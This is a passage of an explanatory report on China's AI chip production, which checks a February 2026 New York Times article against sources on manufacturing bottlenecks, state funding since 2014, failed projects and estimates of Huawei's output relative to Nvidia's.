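# China's AI chip production and The New York Times report of February 2026

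## What the report said and how an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, sold as a package of silicon and memory. The best ones depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the Chinese government has been trying for more than a decade to have all of that work done in China. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), an explainer for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, begins with Made in China 2025, the ten-year industrial plan that Beijing unveiled in 2015. The United States responded with trade restrictions. In 2019 it cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, from American technology, and in 2022 it extended the restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry.

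On 14 February 2026 The New York Times published *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*, by Meaghan Tobin. Tobin reported that China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry and that in 2026 it would make about 2 percent as many AI chips as foreign firms. The gap in memory was 70-fold. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, would need almost two more years to match the chips already sold by Nvidia, the American market leader. Chinese factories had no access to the best tools from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits, and Huawei's chips contained foreign parts.

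The two output figures came from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which Fist co-wrote for IFP, gives both in nearly the same form. It puts Huawei's production at 1 to 2 percent of America's in 2026 and the American lead in memory at 70 to 1. The first figure compares computing power, not numbers of chips, and the second covers only the fast memory that AI chips use. IFP was arguing that Washington should refuse to sell China a better Nvidia chip and should tighten its controls on chipmaking tools, so the arithmetic is worth checking, but IFP's position is no reason to assume it is wrong.

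The technology news site Tom's Hardware repeated the $150 billion figure, citing the newspaper, and warned that it might be a gross underestimate because private and government-linked companies have also invested tens of billions of dollars.

The two-year wait fits Huawei's own timetable. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech in Shanghai, Eric Xu (2025) promised the Ascend 960, part of Huawei's line of AI chips, for the last quarter of 2027. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives the same quarter as the earliest date for a Huawei rival to Nvidia's H200. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 and had already followed it with a newer generation, Blackwell, by the time Tobin wrote. The Ascend 960 would still fall far short of the top Blackwell chip, the B300. Xu's target for it is 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 thousand trillion operations a second, at four-bit precision,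 while the B300's peak is 13.5, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. So "almost two years" was generous to Huawei if it meant matching Blackwell. Huawei now expects one version, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than Xu promised, as Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* for the state-run Global Times.

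The last two claims are the easiest to confirm. Only ASML makes the most advanced printing machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Xu acknowledged the resulting lag in the keynote, saying the Chinese mainland would trail in manufacturing technology "for a relatively long time". Engineers can check for foreign parts with a teardown, opening up a chip to see who made each part. IFP wrote in October 2025 that every known teardown of Huawei's AI chips had found processor silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

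### The parts of an AI chip

Engineers and journalists use the word "chip" for both a bare piece of silicon, called a die, and the finished device. Factories make dozens or hundreds of dies on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. A finished AI chip contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory, which hold the AI model and feed it to the logic dies.

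The memory is DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, stacked to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack typically has eight or twelve DRAM dies and sits right beside the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and usually no transistors. The interposer's thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board's wiring could. The logic dies, memory stacks and interposer together form the package.

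Slow memory can leave part of a chip's logic idle. The B300 can do 13.5 petaFLOPS and read 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so the software must do nearly 1,700 operations for every byte read to keep all the logic busy. Training a model usually involves enough operations, but answering a question often doesn't, because each new word takes another pass through the model's stored numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which Xu scheduled for the end of 2026, holds 144 gigabytes in memory and reads 4 terabytes a second. One pass through a full memory therefore takes 36 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 28 passes a second, however fast its logic is.

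Nvidia's H200 upgraded only the memory of the H100. The H100, from 2022, has one logic die and five HBM stacks. The H200 has the same logic die and six more advanced stacks, and IFP credited its better performance in running models to that change. The B300 has two logic dies and eight stacks.

Large models need many such packages at once. Nvidia sells them in servers of eight and in rack-sized systems of 72, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Such a group is called a scale-up domain. Its chips share the fastest network in the system and work almost as one machine. A cluster links many of these groups over slower connections, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

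### The production steps in order

Production begins with design. Nvidia's engineers decide how many arithmetic units the logic die will have, how data will move between them, and how large the die will be, up to a limit of about 850 square millimetres. They also write the software needed to use the chip. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Huawei is Nvidia's Chinese counterpart. It is followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several startups with modest sales, in the order given in *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

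Engineers design a chip for a particular process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, but the numbers stopped matching any physical measurement long ago. A smaller number means the foundry can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, more densely. Moving a design to another foundry's node requires substantial redesign, so designers choose a foundry early and can't easily switch.

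TSMC in Taiwan is the world's leading foundry, with almost 90 percent of leading-edge capacity according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). China's leading foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), whose process for logic chips is three to five years behind TSMC's, according to CEIAS. Both foundries start from blank wafers, which specialist suppliers make by purifying quartz into silicon, melting it, forming it into a cylinder called an ingot, and slicing the ingot thin.

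The next step is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. A machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and finer patterns leave room for more transistors. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. ASML sells both kinds and is the only maker of EUV machines. SMIC has no EUV machines and has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign machines to their limits, according to the policy journal American Affairs. China is now starting to make its own immersion machines, the more advanced type of DUV machine, which put a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026),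 published in The Straits Times, reports that a group led by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has started mass production, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. The report relies on one unnamed source, and starting production is still some way from running a factory on the machines.

Printing marks the pattern for each layer on the wafer. Etching tools then remove material where the pattern leaves it exposed, and deposition tools add thin films of metal or insulator. An advanced logic wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in etching and deposition tools. China's Naura and AMEC have progressed further than the country's lithography firms and are winning places on domestic production lines, but they still trail in most of the categories that frontier chipmaking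 requires. Factories state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter the process each month.

After the last layer is added, fine probes touch the contacts of each die to test it electrically. The share of dies that pass is the yield. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. AI logic dies are among the largest made, so a foundry with a mediocre process loses a larger share of them than of phone processors.

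The memory is made in a different factory. DRAM makers print their own wafers, thin them, run vertical copper connections through the silicon, and bond the dies into stacks. A stack of twelve HBM3 dies holds 24 gigabytes. SK Hynix of South Korea leads the market, and together with the American firm Micron it has close to 80 percent of it. Samsung has most of the rest. China's main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which CEIAS estimates is three to four years behind. Investors are optimistic despite the gap. Semafor reported that CXMT's stock rose 466 percent on its debut in 2026.

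Advanced packaging then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer. TSMC leads here too. Almost all leading American AI chips use its technique, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), so a single company carries out two of the hardest steps for nearly the whole foreign industry. The China research institute MERICS counts China as a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips, but most of that business consists of putting ordinary single dies into ordinary housings, which is much easier than lining up ten pieces of silicon on an interposer.

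### Why one shortage caps the whole output

A finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If a factory system can supply *L* good logic dies, *M* good memory stacks and *P* packaging slots in a year, and each chip takes *l* dies, *m* stacks and one slot, the most it can finish is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{L}{l},\ \frac{M}{m},\ P\right)$$

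Huawei's position in 2026 shows how unequal the three terms can be. IFP used a projection that CXMT would make 2.2 million HBM stacks that year. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, takes eight stacks, so that would be enough memory for 275,000 chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that 20,000 wafers a month at SMIC would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, and forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. A 910C has two logic dies, so even one million good dies a month would be enough for 500,000 chips a month, more than CXMT's memory could complete in a year. The forecast may well be too optimistic about SMIC, but memory would still set the limit even if the forecast were several times too high. More wafers from SMIC would then not increase the number of 910Cs that Huawei could make with Chinese memory.

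Huawei can get around the limit by using foreign memory, either from old stocks or from smugglers, or by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI added up Huawei's sources of memory and estimated its 2026 production at 1.5 million chips. Half of these are a model that probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower DRAM found in phones and laptops. Using this memory lets Huawei make more chips, but each one has less memory bandwidth.

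The same formula limits foreign firms, but at a much higher level of output. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for its 3 nm wafers was three times what the company could make. IFP found that all three major HBM suppliers were sold out through 2026 and that TSMC's packaging lines were oversubscribed until at least the middle of that year. The foreign output in Tobin's 2 percent comparison is therefore the most the factories could make, and customers wanted much more.

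Lithography affects two terms in the formula, *L* and *M*, so it has no term of its own. Logic and DRAM factories both use light to print circuits, and the older ASML immersion machines that China could still buy in late 2025 can be used to make both 7 nm logic dies and advanced HBM. Banning this one type of machine would reduce both *L* and *M*, which is why IFP put a ban at the top of its recommendations.

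Losses during production reduce every term below what raw capacity would allow. If a package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten is attached correctly 99 times in 100, about 90 percent of packages will work. At 95 times in 100, the figure drops to 60 percent, and most of the failed packages contain good logic dies and good memory that are scrapped too.

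## State funds since 2014 and private capital in 2026

The $150 billion in Tobin's report is roughly what Chinese state funds have raised since 2014 to buy stakes in chip companies. It leaves out most private investment. Most of the money went into factories for simpler chips, so the figure isn't a budget for AI chips.

### The plans of 2014 and 2015

According to Tobin, China was the world's largest chip market in 2014, and 90 percent of the chips its companies used came from abroad. That June the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for building a complete domestic industry by 2030, with interim goals for 2015 and 2020. The 2020 goals, in the translation published by The Wire China (2025), included sales growth of more than 20 percent a year and mass production of chips at 16 and 14 nm. *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry*, a note from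 the American law firm King & Spalding, gives another goal for 2020, which was to meet half of Chinese demand with domestic production.

Vice Premier Ma Kai led the group that carried out the guidelines, with advice from a commission of twelve experts. One of the twelve was Zhao Weiguo, chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, according to American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*. He was helping to steer the policy while his company stood to receive state money. Another member, the engineering professor Wei Shaojun, doubted that China could make everything itself and warned in 2020 that the idea was "getting too hot".

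Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, is usually cited as the source of a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists two targets, 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. But Chinese planners may never have set the 70 percent target specifically for chips. According to *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, the 70 percent applied to "core basic components and key basic materials" across the whole economy. A companion roadmap contained only a baseline projection for chips, which the commission treats as a goal of 50 percent by 2020. American Affairs points out that engineers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted that roadmap without reference to market forces, and the government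 has described it as non-binding. China missed all of these numbers, but the 70 percent figure is a poor measure of what its planners expected.

### The Big Fund and other state support

The guidelines also set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its money comes from the finance ministry, state-owned banks and other state-owned companies. The fund mostly buys shares in chip companies. Unlike with a grant, it can sell a stake later and reinvest the proceeds, so the amount it has invested is not the amount the state has lost.

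The fund has raised money three times. The first round, in 2014, raised 138.7 billion yuan, or about $21 billion. Tom's Hardware describes its purpose as building basic manufacturing capacity so that China would rely less on foreign foundries and memory makers. The second round, in 2019, raised 204 billion yuan for a supply chain that could develop advanced processes and build its own production equipment. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) puts the second round at about $32 billion. The third round closed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion, and aims for full independence, including every tool in the factory. The three rounds total more than 683 billion yuan, or about $94 billion, by the commission's count.

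By mid-2021 the Big Fund had invested $39 billion, almost 70 percent of it in making chips rather than designing them or building chipmaking equipment, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021). Local governments had announced more than 15 funds of their own, worth $25 billion. The association represents American chipmakers, which have an interest in making Chinese subsidies look large, but it breaks down its totals.

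Chinese authorities also supported chipmakers outside the state funds. In 2020 Beijing offered them up to ten years free of corporate tax, which the association valued at more than $20 billion. State banks gave them cheap loans. An OECD study of 21 chip companies around the world found that four Chinese ones received 98 percent of the group's below-market borrowing between 2014 and 2018, worth $4.85 billion. Local officials provided cheap land and electricity. The Boston Consulting Group calculated in 2020 that building and running a chip factory cost 37 percent less in China than in the United States.

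These sums are less exceptional in China than they would be elsewhere. Kennedy (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an estimate that China spent almost $250 billion on industrial policy of all kinds in 2019. Spread over ten years, $150 billion for chips would be $15 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that amount.

### Where the $150 billion comes from

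Tobin gave no source for the figure, which was circulating years before China could have spent that much. At that stage it was a forecast, and it included private money. PCAST, President Obama's council of science advisers, referred in a presentation to "$150 billion in public and state-influenced private funds over 10 years". Its full report, *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*, gave only "over one hundred billion dollars". In December 2017, Segal (2017) told Congress that reported public and private investments came to between $100 billion and $150 billion in total.

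Later writers attributed the $150 billion figure to the 2014 guidelines. ITIF says the guidelines called for that much investment, while the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) says they called for a national fund of that size. The second version can't be right, because Digitimes reported at the time that the central government planned a fund of 120 billion yuan, or $19.3 billion.

Estimates based on actual programmes reached a similar total but covered different things. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put government investment at "well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030". It listed $73 billion in national and local funds, more than $50 billion in grants, equity and cheap loans, and the $20 billion of tax relief. These add up to at least $143 billion, some of which was still years away.

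In May 2024 the association and the Boston Consulting Group published a chart of government support around the world in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). The chart put China's support at $142 billion, all of it in equity funds (the three rounds of the Big Fund plus the local funds). Kennedy drew on this chart, and Tom's Hardware reported the result as spending between 2014 and 2023, 3.6 times the American total. But the third round closed only in May 2024, so that money can't have been spent by 2023. Without it, the chart's total for China would be about $95 billion.

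The commission's wording is the closest to Tobin's. Three months before her article, it wrote that state-led investment "exceeded $150 billion" by 2024, citing the Boston Consulting Group chart and a March 2024 article from the Economist Intelligence Unit. It then added the Big Fund's third round to reach nearly $200 billion. This counts the third round twice if the $150 billion came from the chart, but not if it came from the article, which appeared before the round closed.

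A reasonable estimate of the capital that the Chinese state has set aside for buying stakes in chip companies is $150 billion, give or take perhaps $50 billion, but this is a poor measure of what China has spent on chips. The French think tank Institut Montaigne puts government spending from 2014 to 2024 at €87 billion to €140 billion and says that precision is difficult because so much of the support comes as tax breaks. At the high end, Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023) quotes a figure of $322 billion from an American congressional analysis. That total adds overseas acquisitions and purchases of foreign equipment to the $150 billion first announced, so it combines planned and actual spending.

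Companies' own spending is the largest omission. Analysts at UBS expected private, public and multinational firms in China to spend about $280 billion on chipmaking equipment alone between 2022 and 2028, Tom's Hardware reported. State and company spending cannot simply be added together, because a foundry may buy its tools with money from the Big Fund. But total spending since 2014 is certainly well above $150 billion.

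The sum still looks modest beside the capital spending of one foundry, TSMC, which came to about $178 billion from 2014 to 2023. In January 2026 the company planned to spend another $52 billion to $56 billion that year. TSMC spent nearly all of this on making and packaging logic chips for which it already had customers. The Chinese state divided its money among logic, memory, design, materials and equipment, often in places that had never had a chip factory. Jimmy Goodrich of the RAND Corporation, whom ITIF quotes, thought China would probably need at least another $1 trillion to become truly self-sufficient.

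### What the money bought

Chinese factories made 108.72 billion integrated circuits in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025, according to official statistics, an increase of about 16 percent a year. These totals count a chip that regulates the voltage in a kettle the same as a processor for training AI models, and the great majority of the chips are far simpler than AI processors. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026 would be about three in every million chips at the 2025 rate of output. China can therefore be one of the world's largest chip producers and still make 2 percent as much AI computing power as its competitors.

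The strongest growth was in mature chips, made at 28 nm or larger, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. According to the commission, Chinese firms raised their share of world capacity for mature logic chips from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the Chinese share of mature and commodity chips, a broader category, at about half by 2025. Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, announced that it was moving into AI-related products because of Chinese competition.

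Chinese packaging firms also did well, with 38 percent of the world market for contract assembly and testing in 2020, although mostly for ordinary chips. The number of Chinese chip design firms grew from 582 in 2010 to 3,243 in 2022. ITIF found none of them among the world's 25 largest, and together they earned 8 percent of global design revenue. State money helped create two significant memory manufacturers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), whose storage chips Tom's Hardware calls world-class.

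China met some of the targets in its 2014 guidelines and missed others. Its chip manufacturing grew by nearly 25 percent a year in the years after 2014, faster than planned. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in late 2019, just ahead of the deadline, though in small volumes. The commission put self-sufficiency at 16.6 percent in 2020, far below that year's goal of 40 or 50 percent, and expected it to reach about 30 percent by the end of 2025.

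Even those percentages may overstate Chinese companies' contribution if they include the output of foreign-owned factories in China. Foreign firms owned 30 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity in 2021. American Affairs found that domestic suppliers alone could meet around 10 percent of Chinese demand at about that time. Chinese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 7.6 percent in 2020 to 7.2 percent in 2023. They were making far more chips by 2023, but these were cheap, and the expensive chips still came from abroad.

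Chinese planners still set targets for the number of chips produced. Their targets for 2026 to 2030 include 600 billion chips a year, according to Institut Montaigne. Reaching that number would require growth of less than 5 percent a year. The targets also include full domestic capability below 22 nm and breakthroughs at 7 nm and smaller, which will be much harder to achieve and matter more for AI.

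### Failed projects and corruption

Chinese companies announced more than 110 chip factory projects between 2014 and mid-2021 and promised to invest $196 billion in them. In a 2021 review, the Semiconductor Industry Association found 40 factories in operation, 38 production lines under construction and 14 projects suspended. Actual investment was well below the promised amount.

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, set it up in 2017 and planned to spend 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) to make chips at 14 nm and then 7 nm. They hired TSMC's former head of research to run it. In December 2019 Hongxin held a ceremony for the arrival of an ASML lithography machine, and within weeks it had used the machine as collateral for a bank loan of about 580 million yuan. The local government reported a funding gap in 2020 and took the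 company over. Hongxin dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a chip for sale.

Tsinghua Unigroup was a costlier and more complicated case. Zhao bought companies with borrowed money and tried to buy the American memory maker Micron for about $23 billion, but Micron refused. Unigroup began defaulting on its bonds in late 2020, and a state-backed consortium later took it over. YMTC, which began as a Unigroup subsidiary, kept its factory running and improving through the collapse. In 2025, a court sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve for corruption, a sentence Chinese courts normally commute to life in prison.

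In the summer of 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency also opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Beijing evidently blamed the managers rather than the use of a state fund, since it launched a third round less than two years later that was slightly larger than the first two combined.

Kennedy attributes much of the waste to ordinary incentives. Regional governments favour local firms regardless of ability, and once Beijing names a product as a priority, too many companies enter and the weak ones don't leave. Hongxin fits this description because the district that backed it wanted its own foundry. But waste explains only a little of the shortage of AI chips. Much of Hongxin's money never existed, so it couldn't have been spent on anything better. The commission concluded that China missed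 its goals in sectors where a few strong foreign firms controlled the specialised knowledge. A more careful Big Fund would have faced the same firms.

### Private money in 2025 and 2026

Investors were buying shares in Chinese chip companies well before the AI boom. By mid-2021, 40 semiconductor companies had raised $25.6 billion by listing on Shanghai's STAR market, a board for technology firms, which was more than the first round of the Big Fund. In 2025, investors became willing to pay more for anything connected with AI, and Alibaba's shares rose by more than 94 percent. Alibaba is mainly an online retailer and cloud provider, so investors were betting mostly on its sales of AI services and only slightly on the chips it designs.

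Two designers of graphics processors, Moore Threads and MetaX, followed with listings in Shanghai in December 2025. Moore Threads closed its first day at more than five times the issue price, and MetaX at nearly eight times. Biren, another chip designer, gained 76 percent on its first day in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CXMT gained 466 percent on its debut later that year. These gains did not add to the money the companies raised, because a company receives only the issue price and any gain after that goes to whoever was allotted shares. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan, or $1.1 billion. In September 2026, after its listing, CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM platform, as Ma reported.

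Zhipu and MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, develop AI models and make no chips. Together they raised more than $1 billion. Tobin reported that both were spending far more on cloud services than they earned in revenue. According to the companies' prospectuses, Zhipu had revenue of about 190 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and spent about six times as much, 1.15 billion yuan, on computing services for research. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and paid about $142 million for cloud computing to train its models.

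At that rate, Zhipu's share of the proceeds, about $560 million, would cover its computing bill for less than two years. The money goes to cloud providers that already own chips, including Alibaba and Amazon. This spending raises demand for computing power but does not increase the supply of wafers.

### Why more capital has not meant more chips

Investors pay so much for Chinese AI chip companies partly because the industry can't produce enough chips. A Chinese designer that can get its chips made is almost certain to sell them, because American export controls keep out the best foreign chips and Chinese officials restrict many of the rest. The central government has told data centres to use at least 50 percent domestic chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Shanghai's target for 2027 is 70 percent and Beijing's is 100 percent, and several local governments subsidise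 purchases or rentals of domestic chips. The research firm TrendForce, which CSIS cites, projected that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

This protects a designer's sales but doesn't get its chips made. Moore Threads can use its new capital to hire engineers and bid for wafers. If SMIC's advanced lines are already full, a higher bid takes those wafers from another Chinese designer, and national output stays the same. Raising output requires more lines, which need lithography and inspection machines that foreign governments won't let China buy. Tom's Hardware argued early in 2026 that the industry "can no longer develop further", however much money went into it.

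Chinese firms have spent heavily on the foreign tools they may still buy, and these have raised their output. Money also pays for developing domestic replacements, which can work if a report that a Shanghai-led group has started making immersion lithography machines is right. But this development has taken many years, and ten times the budget doesn't let an engineer test and correct a lens ten times faster. Capital probably has a real effect on how many AI chips China makes in 2030, but it had little effect on how many it could make in 2026.

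In November 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Tencent is very profitable and could have borrowed easily, so money was not the main constraint on its spending.

The shortage also complicates comparisons with American spending on data centres. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in computing over three years, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Together, two of China's biggest spenders would therefore invest roughly $41 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, sixteen times as much, although their figure includes warehouses and offices as well as data centres. American companies have much larger profits to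 invest, but some of the difference arises because Chinese companies could not buy as many chips as they wanted.

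## Estimating how many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 range from less than 1 percent of Nvidia's to about 30 percent. Most of that spread comes from whether analysts counted chips or computing power, since the two measures can differ several times over. Analysts also have little direct evidence. IFP pointed out in October 2025 that most figures for Chinese production come from models of what the factories could make.

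### What to count

Logic dies must be combined with memory to make usable AI chips. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Counting dies as chips would therefore overstate Huawei's output at least fivefold.

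Finished chips are closer to what buyers care about, but they vary widely in speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei makes about 25 percent as many. The average Nvidia chip, however, can do more than six times as much arithmetic. Analysts allow for this by converting chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed:

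$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of each type and *p* is the type's peak speed. Epoch AI measures speed at eight-bit precision, where the H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects therefore equal about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 430,000 chips are older 910Cs, which count for about 0.8 each and add 340,000, bringing Huawei's total to 880,000. Nvidia's chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share drops from 25 percent to under 4 percent.

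The table gives these figures and two others covering only the 240,000 Huawei chips that Epoch AI expects to have Chinese-made HBM. The 120,000 and 21 million figures follow from Epoch AI's other numbers.

| Measure for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Peak arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |
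| Peak arithmetic, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | 0.5% |
| Memory bandwidth (H100-equivalents), Chinese HBM only | 300,000 | about 21 million | 1.4% |

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth because its chips have more of it per unit of arithmetic, which helps when running models. The rows for Chinese HBM are also rather strict, since they exclude 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, whose slower memory isn't HBM but may well be Chinese. Including them would raise the share of peak arithmetic from 0.5 percent to about 2.2 percent.

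The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on how a chip's performance is measured. IFP's October report used the American government's measure for export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. By that measure a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, largely because it can do very fast four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't do. At eight bits the B300 counts as only 2.3. IFP's December report found that AI companies were not yet using the B300's extra four-bit speed to train large models, so the lower figure was fairer for training at that time.

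Peak speeds also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its peak speed is about 80 percent of the H100's.

Comparing revenue would produce yet another result. Epoch AI uses rough prices of $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip and $40,000 for a B300, so a quarter as many Huawei chips as B300s would bring in about an eighth as much money. A year's sales can also include chips made in an earlier year.

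*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts China's total computing power at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two analysts independently reached nearly the same number, one from the supply of chips and the other from the needs of Chinese AI models, but ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten. China accumulated this computing power over several years, partly through imports, so comparing the total with Nvidia's output in a single year would make Chinese production look much too large.

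Finally, an analyst has to decide which country each chip counts toward. IFP counts a chip as American if an American company designed it, even though nearly all of these chips are made in Taiwan. By the same rule, a Huawei chip with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory counts as Chinese.

### From wafers to finished chips

Another way to estimate output is to start with factory capacity. For Huawei in 2026, the first input is SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, which SemiAnalysis put at 60,000 wafers a month. Most of the other inputs are assumptions, and some are little better than guesses. If Huawei gets 75 percent of these wafers and uses half of its share for AI chips and the rest for phones and other products, it would have 22,500 wafers a month for AI chips, or 270,000 a year.

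The 910C's logic dies measure about 665 square millimetres each. A standard wafer has the area of 106 of them, but wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so only about 80 fit. If 47 percent of the dies work, the year's supply is

$$270{,}000 \times 80 \times 0.47 \approx 10 \text{ million good dies}$$

Each 910C needs two dies. If 70 percent of the assembled packages work, there are enough dies for about 3.5 million chips.

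Estimates of the memory supply differ by more than a factor of three. The SemiAnalysis projection that IFP used was 2.2 million HBM stacks from CXMT. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an article on gaps in American export controls, has a best guess of about 7 million for all Chinese makers. The article calls these 7 million "dies", but it says they are enough for about 600,000 chips, and that only works if they are complete stacks. Seven million single DRAM dies would make fewer than a million stacks. With eight stacks in each 910C and the same 70 percent packaging yield, the range is

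$$\frac{2.2 \text{ million}}{8} \times 0.7 \approx 190{,}000 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{7 \text{ million}}{8} \times 0.7 \approx 610{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Memory is by far the scarcer input. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make between 190,000 and 610,000 chips, and it would have dies but no memory for roughly 3 million more. Another million HBM stacks would add almost 90,000 chips.

The assumption that 47 percent of dies work could easily be wrong. IFP cites estimates of only 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's AI chips. But memory would still be the bottleneck unless the lowest yield estimate and the highest memory estimate were both right. With 7 million stacks, dies would run short only if the yield fell to about 8 percent, and with 2.2 million stacks, only if it fell below 3 percent.

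The choice of chip matters more. The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's main HBM chip for the end of 2026, takes four stacks instead of eight. The 2.2 million stacks would be enough for 385,000 of these chips instead of 190,000 910Cs. But each 950DT counts as half an H100, while a 910C counts as 0.8, so doubling the number of chips would raise total computing power by only about a quarter.

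Assumptions about timing can change the estimate even more. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December 2026 and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. The chips finished in 2026 then come from wafers that CXMT starts between about August 2025 and July 2026, when its rate is far below 30,000 a month. These two assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would be if CXMT made 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 and all of them went into chips that year.

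A model like this is useful for identifying the bottleneck, but it can't predict how many chips Huawei will ship, because most of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use foreign HBM or another kind of memory.

### Testing the 2 percent

Tobin quoted Fist's 2 percent figure without explaining how Fist got it or citing IFP's report, so any account of his method is an inference. The October report that Fist co-wrote is the most likely source.

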